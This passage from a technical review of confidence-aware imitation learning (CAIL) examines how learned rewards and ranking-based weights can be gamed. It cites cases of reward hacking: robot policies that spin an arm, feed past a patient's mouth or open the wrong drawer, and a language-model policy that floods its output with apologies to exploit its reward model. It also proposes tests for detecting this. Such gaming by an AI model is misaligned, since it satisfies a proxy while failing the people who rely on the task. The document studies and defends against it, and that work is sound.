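Kostrikov and colleagues also trained a policy on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with a discriminator that always output 0.5, which gives the same positive reward at every step under GAIL's formula. The policy reached about a third of the expert's return, more than behavioral cloning did, even though the reward only encouraged staying upright. On a task where a robot arm had to reach a block quickly, GAIL's reward failed completely even with 600 human demonstrations. Both experiments used GAIL's reward, and a constant output of 0.5 would give zero reward in CAIL. The Hopper result still shows that a high return in a task that can end early is weak evidence that the learned reward captures good behavior.

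### Features that only accompany good trajectories

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right and an agent can learn to run to the right instead of collecting the coin. CAIL's weights can go wrong in the same way. Suppose half of the 200 robot-arm demonstrations are slow and half are fast, and both halves have the same average return. If the better trajectories in the ranking set happen to be slow, weights of 2 on the slow demonstrations and 0 on the fast ones may bring the outer loss to zero. The average return of the weighted data stays the same, so the policy becomes slower but no better.

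Small ranking sets make such coincidences likely. A random order of ten trajectories gets at least 36 of the 45 pairwise comparisons right less than 1 percent of the time. But with 100 independent irrelevant features, there is a 57 percent chance that at least one does this well. With two ranked trajectories, about half of all irrelevant features order them correctly. The discriminator's last hidden layer has 100 units, so many features are available, although they are not independent.

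More rankings do not necessarily solve the problem. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied rewards that predict rankings well but train bad policies. They took an expert policy for each task and replaced varying shares of its actions with random ones, which produced 324 trajectories of very different quality. A neural network learned a reward from all 52,326 pairs, using the Bradley-Terry loss and labels based on the true return. A new policy then trained on that reward for a million steps. The averages over three runs were:

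| Task | Correctly ordered pairs of new trajectories | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned reward scored these failed policies higher than the successful ones, by 45.0 to 3.4 on Reacher. Reinforcement learning had therefore succeeded in optimizing the learned reward, and the fault was in the reward itself. The Reacher policy folded its arm and spun very fast. Fast movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, and the policy followed this correlation to speeds far beyond any in the data. Eight of the reward network's 13 inputs, including the joint speeds, had no direct effect on the true reward. Removing them greatly improved performance.

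In the feeding task, nearly all trajectories approached the patient's mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller absolute distance. The robot then moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the head. Deleting irrelevant inputs cannot fix this error, because the misleading input was relevant to the task.

On Reacher, training the reward on 780 pairs instead of 52,326 lowered its ranking accuracy on new trajectories to 93.9 percent but improved the policy's true return from −42.7 to −13.3. Tien and colleagues found that more data did help on one task, HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose true reward depends mainly on forward speed. The larger datasets there produced a reward that agreed fairly well with the true one.

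These experiments resemble T-REX more than CAIL, because the reward stayed fixed while the policy trained. The Reacher data also differed. CAIL's bad demonstrations spin without reaching the target, so ranking them below the good ones trains the reward to penalize spinning. But the finding that accurate rankings of new trajectories do not guarantee a good policy still applies to CAIL, and it held even with over a thousand times as many comparisons as CAIL's 45.

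The true success rate can also hide such an error. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer, a reward model that scores camera images. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2 percent, but the share of attempts that failed by opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points from 14.1 percent. When the same policy trained on the simulator's own measure of task completion, only success rose clearly. The effect also appeared on a real robot, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3 to 24.2 percent.

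Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85 percent of the time, but it scored a success above a wrong-drawer failure only 54 percent of the time. The overall figure was higher because most other failures made little progress and were easy to recognize.

Luo and colleagues explain the growth with a formula for a policy that maximizes a fixed reward minus a penalty, of strength $\lambda$, for moving away from its starting behavior. When the penalty is strong, the share $p(c)$ of attempts with outcome $c$ changes according to

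$$\frac{\partial \log p(c)}{\partial(1/\lambda)} = \mathbb{E}[r\mid c] - \mathbb{E}[r].$$

An outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts. Before training, the average reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts, so the formula predicts that both outcomes will become more common. A failure can therefore spread even if the reward ranks it below success.

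CAIL could face the same problem if its ranking set contains only obvious failures. For example, if every ranked failure is a bottle dropped near the start, a policy that delivers the bottle but knocks over the obstacle might get almost as much reward as one that delivers it cleanly, and no ranked comparison would reveal this.

Language models provide another example. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses with apologies. The policy produced more and more apologies, and training collapsed.

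### Information that the final weights do not contain

CAIL keeps training the same discriminator while the weights change, which creates another way to fit the rankings. Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues studied this "warm start" in *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (2022) by compressing a collection of images into a few synthetic ones. The inner problem trains a classifier on the synthetic images, and the outer problem adjusts those images until the classifier works on the original collection.

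One experiment on handwritten digits used a single synthetic image with an adjustable label. The classifier that trained while the image was changing reached 90.8 percent accuracy on the original digits. A new classifier trained only on the final image reached 12.9 percent, little better than guessing among ten digits. With ten synthetic images, the figures were 97.5 and 17.1 percent. The first classifier had trained on many versions of the image and retained information from each, but the final image contained very little of that information.

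CAIL's discriminator can retain information from earlier weights in the same way. Its low outer loss would then reflect the whole history of the weights, and retraining from scratch with only the final weights might not reproduce the ranking. Vicol and colleagues list example reweighting among the problems that have more free parameters than the data determine at both levels, citing Ren and colleagues' image-classification method. A ranking of ten trajectories contains at most about 22 bits, so the discriminator would need to retain little information to reproduce it.

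This does not have to harm the policy. In the digit experiment, the retained information made the classifier better at the outer task. This becomes a problem when the ranking set is a poor sample of the task, or when someone reuses the final weights to train a new policy or judge the demonstrators.

Theory gives little guidance on how large the effect would be in CAIL. El Khoury, Vaiter and Pauwels (2026), in *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks*, prove bounds on how errors shrink with more data when both levels are least-squares problems and very wide two-layer networks train with early stopping. In experiments outside that setting, they find that the bilevel structure favors certain solutions depending on the starting parameters, which can improve performance. CAIL has a ranking loss and an adversarial learner, so the bounds do not apply.

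### How well CAIL's design resists gaming

Because the weights average 1, a trajectory that makes up 1/200 of the data can have a weight of at most 200, which adds at most $\log 200 = 5.3$ to its reward at each step. The reward can decrease without limit, since $\log\beta$ falls without bound as the weight approaches zero. Shifts of about 0.1 per step were enough to reverse the order of two trajectories in the memorizing example, so normalization rules out little except scaling all the weights together. Keeping every weight between 0.5 and 2 is stricter, but it still allows the total reward of a 50-step trajectory to shift by about 35 in either direction.

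Continued imitation is a stronger defense, especially against a policy that exploits errors in the reward. Tien and colleagues' reward function stayed fixed however fast the arm spun, whereas CAIL's discriminator keeps training on the policy's latest behavior. If the policy begins to move in a way that no demonstrator did, the discriminator learns to recognize that movement and the reward for it falls, so this kind of exploitation should be temporary.

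Tien and colleagues tried a similar protection, subtracting a penalty for leaving the training data, estimated with a discriminator trained in advance. The policy exploited the penalty too, and performance got worse. They did not update the discriminator during reinforcement learning, so the failure is stronger evidence about fixed penalties than about CAIL.

Imitation protects only against behavior that is missing from the demonstrations. A policy that matches the weighted data earns the same return as those data, so if the weights favor collisions, the policy will learn to collide. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, wrong-drawer failures kept increasing as the policy moved away from its starting point, and gentler optimization only slowed the increase, because the initial policy already made this mistake 14 percent of the time. Bad weights are therefore a greater concern for CAIL than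 behavior that doesn't appear in the demonstrations.

A plot in the appendix of *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* shows that the average weights put the five demonstrators in the correct order. This is the best published evidence about the weights. A random order would be correct only one time in 120, so the weights almost certainly contain some information about quality.

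But memorizing could produce the same plot. Suppose each demonstrator supplied 40 trajectories, two of which are in the ranking set. Tripling the weights of the best demonstrator's two ranked trajectories raises that demonstrator's average weight from 1 to 1.1. Setting the worst demonstrator's two to zero lowers that demonstrator's average to 0.95. So the order can be correct even if the weights of the 190 unranked trajectories never change. A feature that the better demonstrators happen to share would also give the correct order. Plotting the averages for the unranked trajectories alone would rule out memorizing, and anyone who reruns CAIL can do this without further experiments.

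### Testing for gaming

No single test covers every route:

| Test | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rank trajectories held out of training | Memorizing, and ties if they count as errors | Misleading features that the held-out trajectories share |
| Rank pairs of equal length | Ranking by length | Other misleading features |
| Replace the reward with a constant | How much length alone can achieve | Errors unrelated to length |
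| Retrain from scratch with the final weights | Information that only the old discriminator contains | Weights that consistently favor the wrong demonstrations |
| Grade new runs of the policy | Harm to the current policy | The cause, and errors that appear only in new conditions |

The held-out trajectories should not appear in the ranking set or the demonstrations. A gap smaller than a chosen threshold, such as a tenth of the typical gap between trajectories, should count as a tie, and so as an error. A good result rules out memorizing, but it does not establish that the reward is safe to optimize, since Tien and colleagues' rewards would have passed this test easily. The held-out trajectories are more informative if they break a suspected correlation, such as one between speed and success, by including a fast success and a slow failure.

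The length test works best on pairs in which the better trajectory is shorter, because a reward that relies on length ranks them wrongly. If there are none, pairs within about 5 percent of each other's length will do. Cutting the longer trajectory to match the shorter one is risky, since the cut may remove the delivery or collision that decides which is better. Fixed-length tasks such as Reacher do not need this test.

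The quick version of the constant-reward probe orders the trajectories in the ranking set by length, first from longest to shortest and then in reverse. If either order gets 40 of the 45 comparisons right, a low outer loss is weak evidence of what the reward has learned, and the builder should rank different trajectories before training. The slow version trains a policy on a constant reward, as Kostrikov and colleagues did on Hopper. For AIRL, the constant has to be set directly, for example to 0.1 and then to −0.1. If the policy's true return is close to CAIL's, the learned reward has contributed little beyond the effect of episode length.

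Retraining means discarding the discriminator and the policy, freezing the final confidence weights and running AIRL again. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* argues that evaluating only the policy trained alongside a reward can hide the reward's failure to train a new policy. That argument concerns rewards learned from preferences. For CAIL, testing the weights is fairer and more informative than training a new policy on the final reward, because that reward may be flat even if everything went well.

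The first retraining run should use the same number of steps as the original. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), new policies trained on repaired rewards performed nearly optimally in traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic simulation. But the glucose policy got worse when it trained for much longer than the policies used during the repair. A second, longer run with CAIL's final weights would show whether its results also depend on training time.

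Grading new runs is the most direct test because it measures what the policy does. In simulation, the program can compute the true return. On a real robot, a person can rank new runs from CAIL and AIRL without knowing which method produced each one. If CAIL's runs are no better, a low outer loss does not justify trusting the weights. The grader should also record how each failed run went wrong, since a success rate alone would not have shown the extra wrong-drawer failures.

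These runs can also test the induced reward, but only if they are compared with one another. CAIL trains its discriminator to score demonstrations above the policy's own behavior, so a new run that scores lower than a demonstration is not necessarily worse.

Luo and colleagues' formula suggests a further check. The builder runs the initial policy, sorts the failures by type and compares each type's average reward with the average over the runs it could replace, which for the drawer task means all runs. A type with a higher average is likely to become more common. This rule gave the right prediction in all nine of their studies, using 120 to 512 runs, compared with 5,040 for one training run. Their reward was fixed, but CAIL's changes during training, so the check would have to be repeated at several points.

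New runs become less useful for testing the reward as the policy improves. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows this for checkers that cover one part of a task. Suppose that success requires avoiding the obstacle and delivering the bottle, and that a checker detects collisions perfectly. Let $q$ be the share of failed runs that had no collision. The chance that the checker scores a random success above a random failure, counting ties as half, is $1 - q/2$. If the policy rarely collides and $q$ is 0.97, the result is 0.515, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance, even though the checker detects every collision. Retraining the checker on those runs can make it worse, because they contain almost no collisions. The paper recommends testing each checker on failures of the part it covers. A builder should therefore keep some recorded collisions in the test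 set even after the policy has stopped colliding.

New runs also cannot reveal an error that has no effect under the current conditions. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a learned reward that differed substantially from the true one, although policies trained on it earned almost identical returns in two simple environments. In a third environment, the learned reward would have sent the agent to an object that destroyed the goal. Moving the obstacle or changing the bottle's starting position can expose such errors before the robot goes into use.

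If the new runs are poor, adding them to the ranking set may not be enough. Tien and colleagues tried this for 50 rounds. In each round, they compared ten new trajectories with one another and with the old ones, then continued training both the reward and the policy. The reward still ranked test trajectories accurately, but the policy still performed badly. It is better to look for the cause first by checking the unranked weights and the pairs matched for length, then use the reversed-ranking control to test whether the rankings influenced the policy at all.

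## Reported results and the choice between methods

CAIL had the highest average return on all four tasks in its main experiments, and 2IWIL came second each time. The lead over 2IWIL is large and statistically clear on Reacher and the real robot arm, but on Ant and the simulated arm it could be due to chance.

### The main results

Zhang and colleagues tested CAIL on Reacher, Ant and two robot arms, a simulated Franka Panda and a real UR5e. The Reacher and Ant demonstrations came in equal shares from five stages of one policy's training, and the team made the arm demonstrations by hand. On every task, CAIL and T-REX received a ranking of 5 percent of the trajectories.

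The *Appendix of Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* gives the average returns with their standard deviations, and success rates over 100 trials:

| | Reacher | Ant | Simulated arm | Real arm | Success, simulated | Success, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIL | −7.8 ± 1.5 | 3,826 ± 940 | −63 ± 51 | −34 ± 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2IWIL | −23.1 ± 3.8 | 3,474 ± 272 | −121 ± 123 | −52 ± 7 | 100% | 83% |
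| AIRL | −25.9 ± 2.3 | 3,016 ± 1,029 | −237 ± 230 | −598 ± 752 | 87% | 33% |
| T-REX | −66.4 ± 21.3 | −1,868 ± 318 | −1,934 ± 381 | −2,004 ± 33 | 0% | 0% |
| Optimal demonstrations | −4.3 | 4,787 | −35 | −31 | | |

On Reacher, CAIL closed 84 percent of the gap in return between AIRL and the optimal demonstrations, while 2IWIL closed 13 percent. The figures for CAIL and 2IWIL were 46 and 26 percent on Ant, 86 and 58 percent on the simulated arm, and 99 and 96 percent on the real arm. On the real arm, 2IWIL's simpler weighting achieved nearly all of the improvement in return, but not in success rate.

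The returns on the arms depend heavily on the penalty of 2,000 for dropping the bottle or moving the obstacle. In simulation, AIRL failed 13 of its 100 trials. If every failure incurred the penalty, that alone would lower the average by 260, so accidents can explain most of AIRL's poor return. 2IWIL had no failures there and lost return only by taking longer detours. On the real arm it failed 17 times, yet its average return was −52. One accident in 100 runs would lower the average by 20, so nearly all of those failures were probably runs that ran out of time. (T-REX's average of about −2,000 suggests that discounting hardly reduced the penalty.)

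### How strong the evidence is

For two methods with average returns $m_1$ and $m_2$, standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, and $n$ training runs each, a standard test statistic is

$$t = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{(s_1^2+s_2^2)/n}}.$$

On Ant, CAIL leads 2IWIL by 352 points. With ten runs, the denominator of the t-statistic is 310, so $t = 1.14$ and the one-sided p-value is 0.14. If the two methods were equally good, a lead at least this large would occur about one time in seven.

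The published p-values match the table of returns if each method had ten runs. Because the appendix gives the number as both ten and five, it is worth calculating both:

| Task | CAIL compared with | Published p | Ten runs | Five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | T-REX | 0.000005 | 0.000005 | 0.002 |
| Reacher | 2IWIL | not given | 0.00000003 | 0.0002 |
| Ant | 2IWIL | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
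| Ant | AIRL | not given | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Simulated arm | 2IWIL | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0.19 |
| Real arm | AIRL | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.08 |
| Real arm | 2IWIL | not given | 0.00001 | 0.002 |

Zhang and colleagues name T-REX as the closest baseline on Reacher and AIRL as the closest on the real arm, although 2IWIL's average was much closer to CAIL's on both. They seem to have used "closest" to mean the baseline with the highest p-value. T-REX and AIRL varied so much between runs that their comparisons with CAIL gave higher p-values despite the larger differences in averages. This choice understates the evidence for CAIL, because the comparison with 2IWIL is more relevant and more convincing on both tasks.

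The abstract's claim that CAIL "significantly outperforms" other methods is too broad. With ten runs, the 95 percent interval for its lead over 2IWIL on Ant goes from about −330 to 1,040. If the true lead is 352, detecting it with 80 percent probability would require about 48 runs of each method. The CAIL runs alone would take nine and a half days on the processor used in the paper.

The success rates on the real arm, 100 against 83 out of 100, may not be decisive because trials of the same trained policy are not independent. If the 100 trials came from five training runs with 20 trials each, one bad policy could account for all 17 failures.

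### Other mixtures of demonstrations

Zhang and colleagues also varied the Reacher data. In one series, 20 percent of the demonstrations were optimal and the rest came from a single weaker policy, whose quality they changed. In another, they changed the share of optimal demonstrations. They report that CAIL performed about as well as the other methods or better throughout, while the others' performance dropped sharply at some quality levels.

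A harder test used the Ant data without the optimal demonstrations. CAIL again had the highest return, and this time its lead over 2IWIL was significant (p = 0.0067). This is the best evidence that CAIL can be useful when none of the demonstrations are optimal. The p-value applies only to the comparison with 2IWIL, so it does not establish that CAIL outperformed the best remaining demonstrator.

### The labels that 2IWIL received

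2IWIL is designed for probability scores. Here, as in the label experiment, Zhang and colleagues instead gave it evenly spaced scores based on the ranking, from 1 for the best trajectory to 0 for the worst.

Suppose that the ten ranked trajectories include two from each of the five demonstrators, that the demonstrators behave differently enough to tell apart, and that 2IWIL's classifier reproduces these scores on the unranked data. 2IWIL divides each score by the average score, so the demonstrators contribute as follows:

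| Demonstrator | Scores | Share of the weighted data | Share with correct scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 1.00, 0.89 | 38% | 100% |
| Second | 0.78, 0.67 | 29% | 0% |
| Third | 0.56, 0.44 | 20% | 0% |
| Fourth | 0.33, 0.22 | 11% | 0% |
| Worst | 0.11, 0 | 2% | 0% |

Even with a perfect classifier, then, 62 percent of the data that 2IWIL imitates would come from policies that are not optimal.

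The effect on the return can be estimated from a similar set of Ant demonstrators, which Jung, Lee and Yoon produced with CAIL's public code for *Sample-efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2024). Their average returns were 789, 2,115, 2,947, 3,740 and 4,787. The last figure equals the return of CAIL's optimal demonstrations, though CAIL's weaker demonstrators may have differed. Perfect imitation of the unweighted mixture would have a return of 2,876. The evenly spaced scores would raise this to 3,731, and correct scores would raise it to 4,787. In CAIL's experiment, AIRL scored 3,016 and 2IWIL scored 3,474, so poor labels could explain most of 2IWIL's shortfall on Ant.

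Giving 2IWIL these scores was a fair test of which method makes better use of a ranking, but not of which would perform better with accurate confidence scores. A fairer baseline for rankings would score the top two trajectories 1 and the other eight 0. In the example, this recovers the correct scores, but the annotator has to know that about a fifth of the data is optimal.

The methods also used different inner learners. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt 2IWIL on AIRL, but IC-GAIL is a variant of GAIL, which did much worse than AIRL on Reacher. On that task, IC-GAIL improved on GAIL by 5.5 points, while 2IWIL improved on AIRL by 2.9. IC-GAIL's low score of −55.4 is therefore weak evidence against its way of using confidence.

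Other researchers have found 2IWIL stronger with better labels. Wang and colleagues supplied it with scores based on the true reward when they tested UID, an adversarial method that uses no quality labels. 2IWIL performed only slightly worse than UID on Ant and Walker2d. T-REX did poorly in most of these tests, as it did in CAIL's experiments, so its failures are not unique to CAIL's implementation.

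### An independent test of CAIL

CAIL has had few independent tests. Jung and colleagues tested it on five simulated robots, using only 100 state-action pairs for Ant, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and 20 for the other two. Between 25 and 75 percent of the pairs were optimal. They ran each method three times.

Their two statements about CAIL seem to conflict. In the appendix, they report that CAIL was not superior to "2IWIL or RIL-CO" on any task. (RIL-CO is designed for data in which most demonstrations are optimal.) In the main text, they state that on Ant their method improved on 2IWIL by 288 percent and on CAIL by 208 percent, on average. If these percentages compare average returns, CAIL scored 26 percent higher than 2IWIL, since $3.88/3.08 = 1.26$.

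There are two ways to reconcile the appendix with the main text. The appendix may mean that CAIL never beat both 2IWIL and RIL-CO on the same task, in which case it could have beaten 2IWIL on Ant but lost to RIL-CO. Or the main text may average the percentage improvements, which would let one very low score dominate the average. With 25 percent optimal data, a learner that appears to be plain 2IWIL scored 478 on Ant, against 3,966 for the full method, an improvement of 729 percent. If the average over three mixtures is 288 percent, the other two average about 67 percent. CAIL could have lost to 2IWIL on both of those and still have the better average. Jung and colleagues plot the scores for each mixture without tabulating them, so their published numbers aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

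The test is weak evidence of how CAIL performs under its intended conditions. A full Ant trajectory has up to 1,000 steps, so 100 pairs are only a tenth of one trajectory, while CAIL's own experiment had 200,000 steps. CAIL also needs ranked trajectories, and Jung and colleagues don't explain how they ranked such fragments. They suggest that this mismatch caused CAIL's poor results.

The inner learner may also cause poor results. When AIRL fails on entirely optimal data, no choice of weights can fix the problem. Given 100 pairs from an expert with a return of 5,455 on HalfCheetah, AIRL scored −214, while GAIL scored 2,035. On Walker2d, AIRL scored 910 and GAIL 3,513.

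With so little data, better features can matter more than better weights. Jung and colleagues added networks that learn to represent states and actions by predicting the next state and ignoring artificial corruption in the input. With 25 optimal and 75 non-optimal pairs, combining these networks with 2IWIL's weights raised the Ant score from 478 to 3,765. Training took about 20 hours on one graphics card.

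### Learning weights without practice: ILMAR

CAIL's policy has to run in a simulator or on a robot throughout training. In *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker*, Fan, He and colleagues (2024) present ILMAR, a related bilevel method that learns only from recordings. It starts from behavioral cloning and learns a weight for each demonstrated action. It needs a few trajectories known to come from an expert, in addition to the mixed data.

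ILMAR trains a network $C$ to estimate the probability that a demonstrated action is better than what the current policy would do in the same state. The weight $w$ equals this probability when it is above one half and is zero otherwise. ILMAR then trains the policy to minimize the weighted cloning loss, the average of $-w(s,a)\log\pi(a|s)$. A mediocre demonstration can therefore help early in training and lose its influence as the policy improves.

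Two losses train the network. The direct loss uses comparisons whose answers are assumed in advance: an expert's action is at least as good as the policy's, and both are better than a random action. (The printed formula minimizes an expression that it should maximize, so an implementation has to reverse the sign.) The bilevel loss measures how well the policy predicts the expert's actions after one weighted training step:

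$$\mathcal{L}_{meta} = -\frac{1}{|D_E|}\sum_{(s,a)\in D_E}\log\pi_{\theta'}(a|s),$$

where $D_E$ is the expert data and $\theta'$ contains the policy's parameters after the step. With $g_k$ as the gradient of demonstration $k$'s share of the unweighted cloning loss, the derivative with respect to its weight is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{meta}}{\partial w_k} = -\mu\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{meta}(\theta')^\top g_k.$$

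ILMAR uses the same formula as CAIL's confidence gradient, but with a different outer loss. An action gains weight if cloning it also makes the expert's actions more likely. ILMAR keeps the training step, which CAIL discards. Its outer loss also evaluates the policy directly, so a flat reward cannot minimize it. But it evaluates the policy only in states that the expert visited, so it may not show what happens when the robot drifts away from them.

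Fan and colleagues tested ILMAR on four simulated robots with one known expert trajectory. The mixed data contained 400 more expert trajectories, without labels, and 100, 400 or 1,600 from weaker policies. On a scale from 0 for a random policy to 100 for the expert, the average scores were:

| Expert share of the mixed data | Plain cloning | ISW-BC | ILMAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 98.4 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
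| 50% | 89.3 | 96.4 | 97.5 |
| 20% | 71.0 | 77.3 | 93.2 |

ISW-BC, the best of the other methods in the hardest setting, weights demonstrations by how much they resemble the expert's. When 80 percent of the data was good, plain cloning performed almost as well as the expert, so no weighting method could improve on it much.

The 16-point lead in the hardest setting is probably too favorable to ILMAR. Fan and colleagues tuned the strengths of its two losses separately for each robot in that same setting, and the tuning search they show used one of the five random seeds from the final test. The other methods kept their published settings. In a second test, with five expert trajectories and both strengths fixed at 1, ILMAR led ISW-BC by 6 points (90.9 to 84.9).

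Adding the bilevel loss gives similar gains across methods. It raised the score of ILMAR's direct loss from 87.8 to 93.2. In the test with five expert trajectories, it raised ISW-BC from 84.9 to 90.0 and DemoDICE, another weighting method, from 69.6 to 75.5. Used alone, the bilevel loss scored only 58.6, well below plain cloning, and the results varied greatly between seeds.

CAIL also sets its weights using only its outer loss, so this result suggests that CAIL might improve with an added loss that directly penalizes giving a lower-ranked trajectory a higher average weight than a better one. Nobody has tested this in CAIL, and the effect may differ there because the inner learner is adversarial.

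ILMAR also provides better evidence than CAIL that its weights are informative about individual steps. The rank correlation between the weights and the true rewards of individual actions was 0.79 on Ant and 0.72 on Humanoid, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Fan and colleagues did not run CAIL because, they said, it needs extensive interaction with the environment. A comparison on the same data would still be possible. In a random sample of ten trajectories from CAIL's Reacher or Ant data, the best comes from the optimal policy about 90 percent of the time, so an annotator who ranks the ten will usually also find an expert trajectory for ILMAR. If the best of the ten is mediocre, ILMAR will use a mediocre demonstrator as its target, while CAIL assumes only that the ranking is correct.

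### Cleaning or scoring the data first

A two-stage method cleans or scores the demonstrations before imitation begins. This makes mistakes easier to find, because a person can inspect the resulting data before training a policy. But the second stage cannot correct errors made in the first.

DP-IL, the diffusion method of Wang and colleagues, changes the demonstrations by adding noise and then removing it, instead of weighting them. This process can produce actions that nobody demonstrated, which weighting cannot do. The builder has to add enough noise to remove the mistakes without erasing what was useful in the original demonstrations.

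Wang and colleagues combined DP-IL with behavioral cloning and tested it on 24 datasets from four simulated robots. Some datasets contained an expert's actions with added noise, and others came from unfinished policies. DP-IL had the highest average on 20 of the 24. With the mildest noise, it raised the return of cloning from 859 to 4,042 on HalfCheetah but lowered it from 3,090 to 1,825 on Hopper, so cleaning can damage data that are already good. The table reports each dataset's result at its best noise setting, which ranged from 1 to 100 steps. Finding that setting on a new task would require running several trained policies.

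The small test on human data used ten recordings of people moving a nut toward a peg with a simulated arm, and treated the best two as optimal. Over 50 runs, DP-IL succeeded 43 times, the weighting method DWBC 41 times, and plain cloning 38 times. These differences are too small to choose between the methods.

When a task has a simple geometric rule for a good movement, the rule can score each step without a learned model. Bu and colleagues' straight-line rule needs no labels, only a maximum angle between the robot's movement and the direction of the target. They found that angles from 20 to 60 degrees worked best. Their inner learner, IQ-Learn, learns a single value function that determines both the discriminator and the policy, so the two are not trained against each other. Training the policy still requires interaction with the environment. The rule's scores are also wrong wherever the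 correct path bends around an obstacle, as in CAIL's robot-arm task.

UID needs the least information about demonstration quality. It assumes a fixed share of the demonstrations resembles the policy's current behavior, and corrects the discriminator's loss so that this share no longer counts as good. Early in training, the policy is poor, so the correction mostly affects poor demonstrations and the policy learns from the better ones. Wang and colleagues found a statistically significant improvement over GAIL in four of six tests on simulated robots.

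UID's theorem shows that training reaches its optimum only when the policy matches the entire demonstration set, including the bad demonstrations, so the benefit over GAIL should disappear with enough training. It is therefore worth saving several versions of the policy during training and comparing them in new runs, though someone has to judge those runs, which training itself does not require.

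### Measuring each demonstration's effect on performance

CAIL and ILMAR judge demonstrations by an indirect measure, such as a ranking or a match with expert actions. A more direct approach is to measure how much each demonstration contributes to the policy's success. In principle, removing one demonstration and retraining would show this, but the effect on success is usually tiny. Reliably detecting a change from 50 to 51 percent success takes about 39,000 graded runs of each version of the policy.

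Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. For a policy trained by weighted cloning, let $\eta$ be its expected return, $\theta^*$ its trained parameters and $H$ the Hessian of the cloning loss. A small increase in demonstration $k$'s weight changes the return at the rate

$$\frac{d\eta}{dw_k} = -\nabla\eta(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}g_k.$$

This is the implicit differentiation formula from the discussion of CAIL's weight updates, with the policy's actual return in place of the ranking loss. Reinforcement learning provides an estimate of $\nabla\eta$ from $m$ graded runs:

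$$\nabla\eta \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m (R_j-\bar R)\sum_t\nabla\log\pi(a_t|s_t),$$

where $R_j$ is the return of run $j$ and $\bar R$ is the average. A demonstration has a positive influence if cloning it makes the actions in successful runs more likely and those in failed runs less likely. CUPID, a 2025 method for curating robot data, estimates the influence of demonstrations from graded runs in this way.

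The same runs serve for every demonstration, so the method does not need thousands of new runs for each one. But the policy must sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, because the estimate is zero if all runs have the same return. The formula also describes only small changes in weight, and removing a third of the data is a large change, so a builder has to retrain and test the policy to confirm that the selection helped.

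### Choosing a method

The first choice depends on whether the robot can practice. CAIL took about 12 hours per run on the simulated arm and 39 hours on the real one. If that much practice is too slow or dangerous, the realistic options are cloning and its weighted variants. The second choice depends on what someone can reliably provide:

| Available information | Practice during training? | Method to try | Main risk |
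|---|---|---|---|
| About 80% of the data is good | No | Plain cloning | Compounding error with few demonstrations |
| A few known expert trajectories | No | ILMAR, or ISW-BC with the bilevel loss | Wrong target if the "expert" is mediocre |
| Expert trajectories, and flaws that look like noise | No | DP-IL | Damage to good data |
| A ranking of ten or more trajectories | Yes | CAIL | Weights that fit the ranking but not the task |
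| Accurate confidence scores | Yes | 2IWIL | Errors in the scores |
| A reliable geometric rule | Yes | Step-by-step scoring | Failure where the rule does not apply |
| No information about quality | Yes | UID | Eventual imitation of the bad data |
| Many graded runs of a trained policy | Only to collect those runs | Influence estimates | Selections that do not help after retraining |

CAIL is therefore best suited to tasks with a good simulator, complete demonstrations of widely varying quality, and an annotator who can rank trajectories but not score them. Someone in that position should still run AIRL without weights first, then 2IWIL with scores of 1 for the top-ranked trajectories and 0 for the others. Both use CAIL's inner learner, so most of the code carries over. If 2IWIL does as well as CAIL, it is the better choice because it has no outer loop to tune.

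With only a few hundred state-action pairs, collecting complete trajectories or learning better features from the policy's own rollouts is likely to help more than starting with CAIL or a more elaborate weighting scheme. If an expert can record even one good demonstration, it makes sense to ask for that before asking for rankings, because the recording can train ILMAR and also serve as the top of a later ranking.
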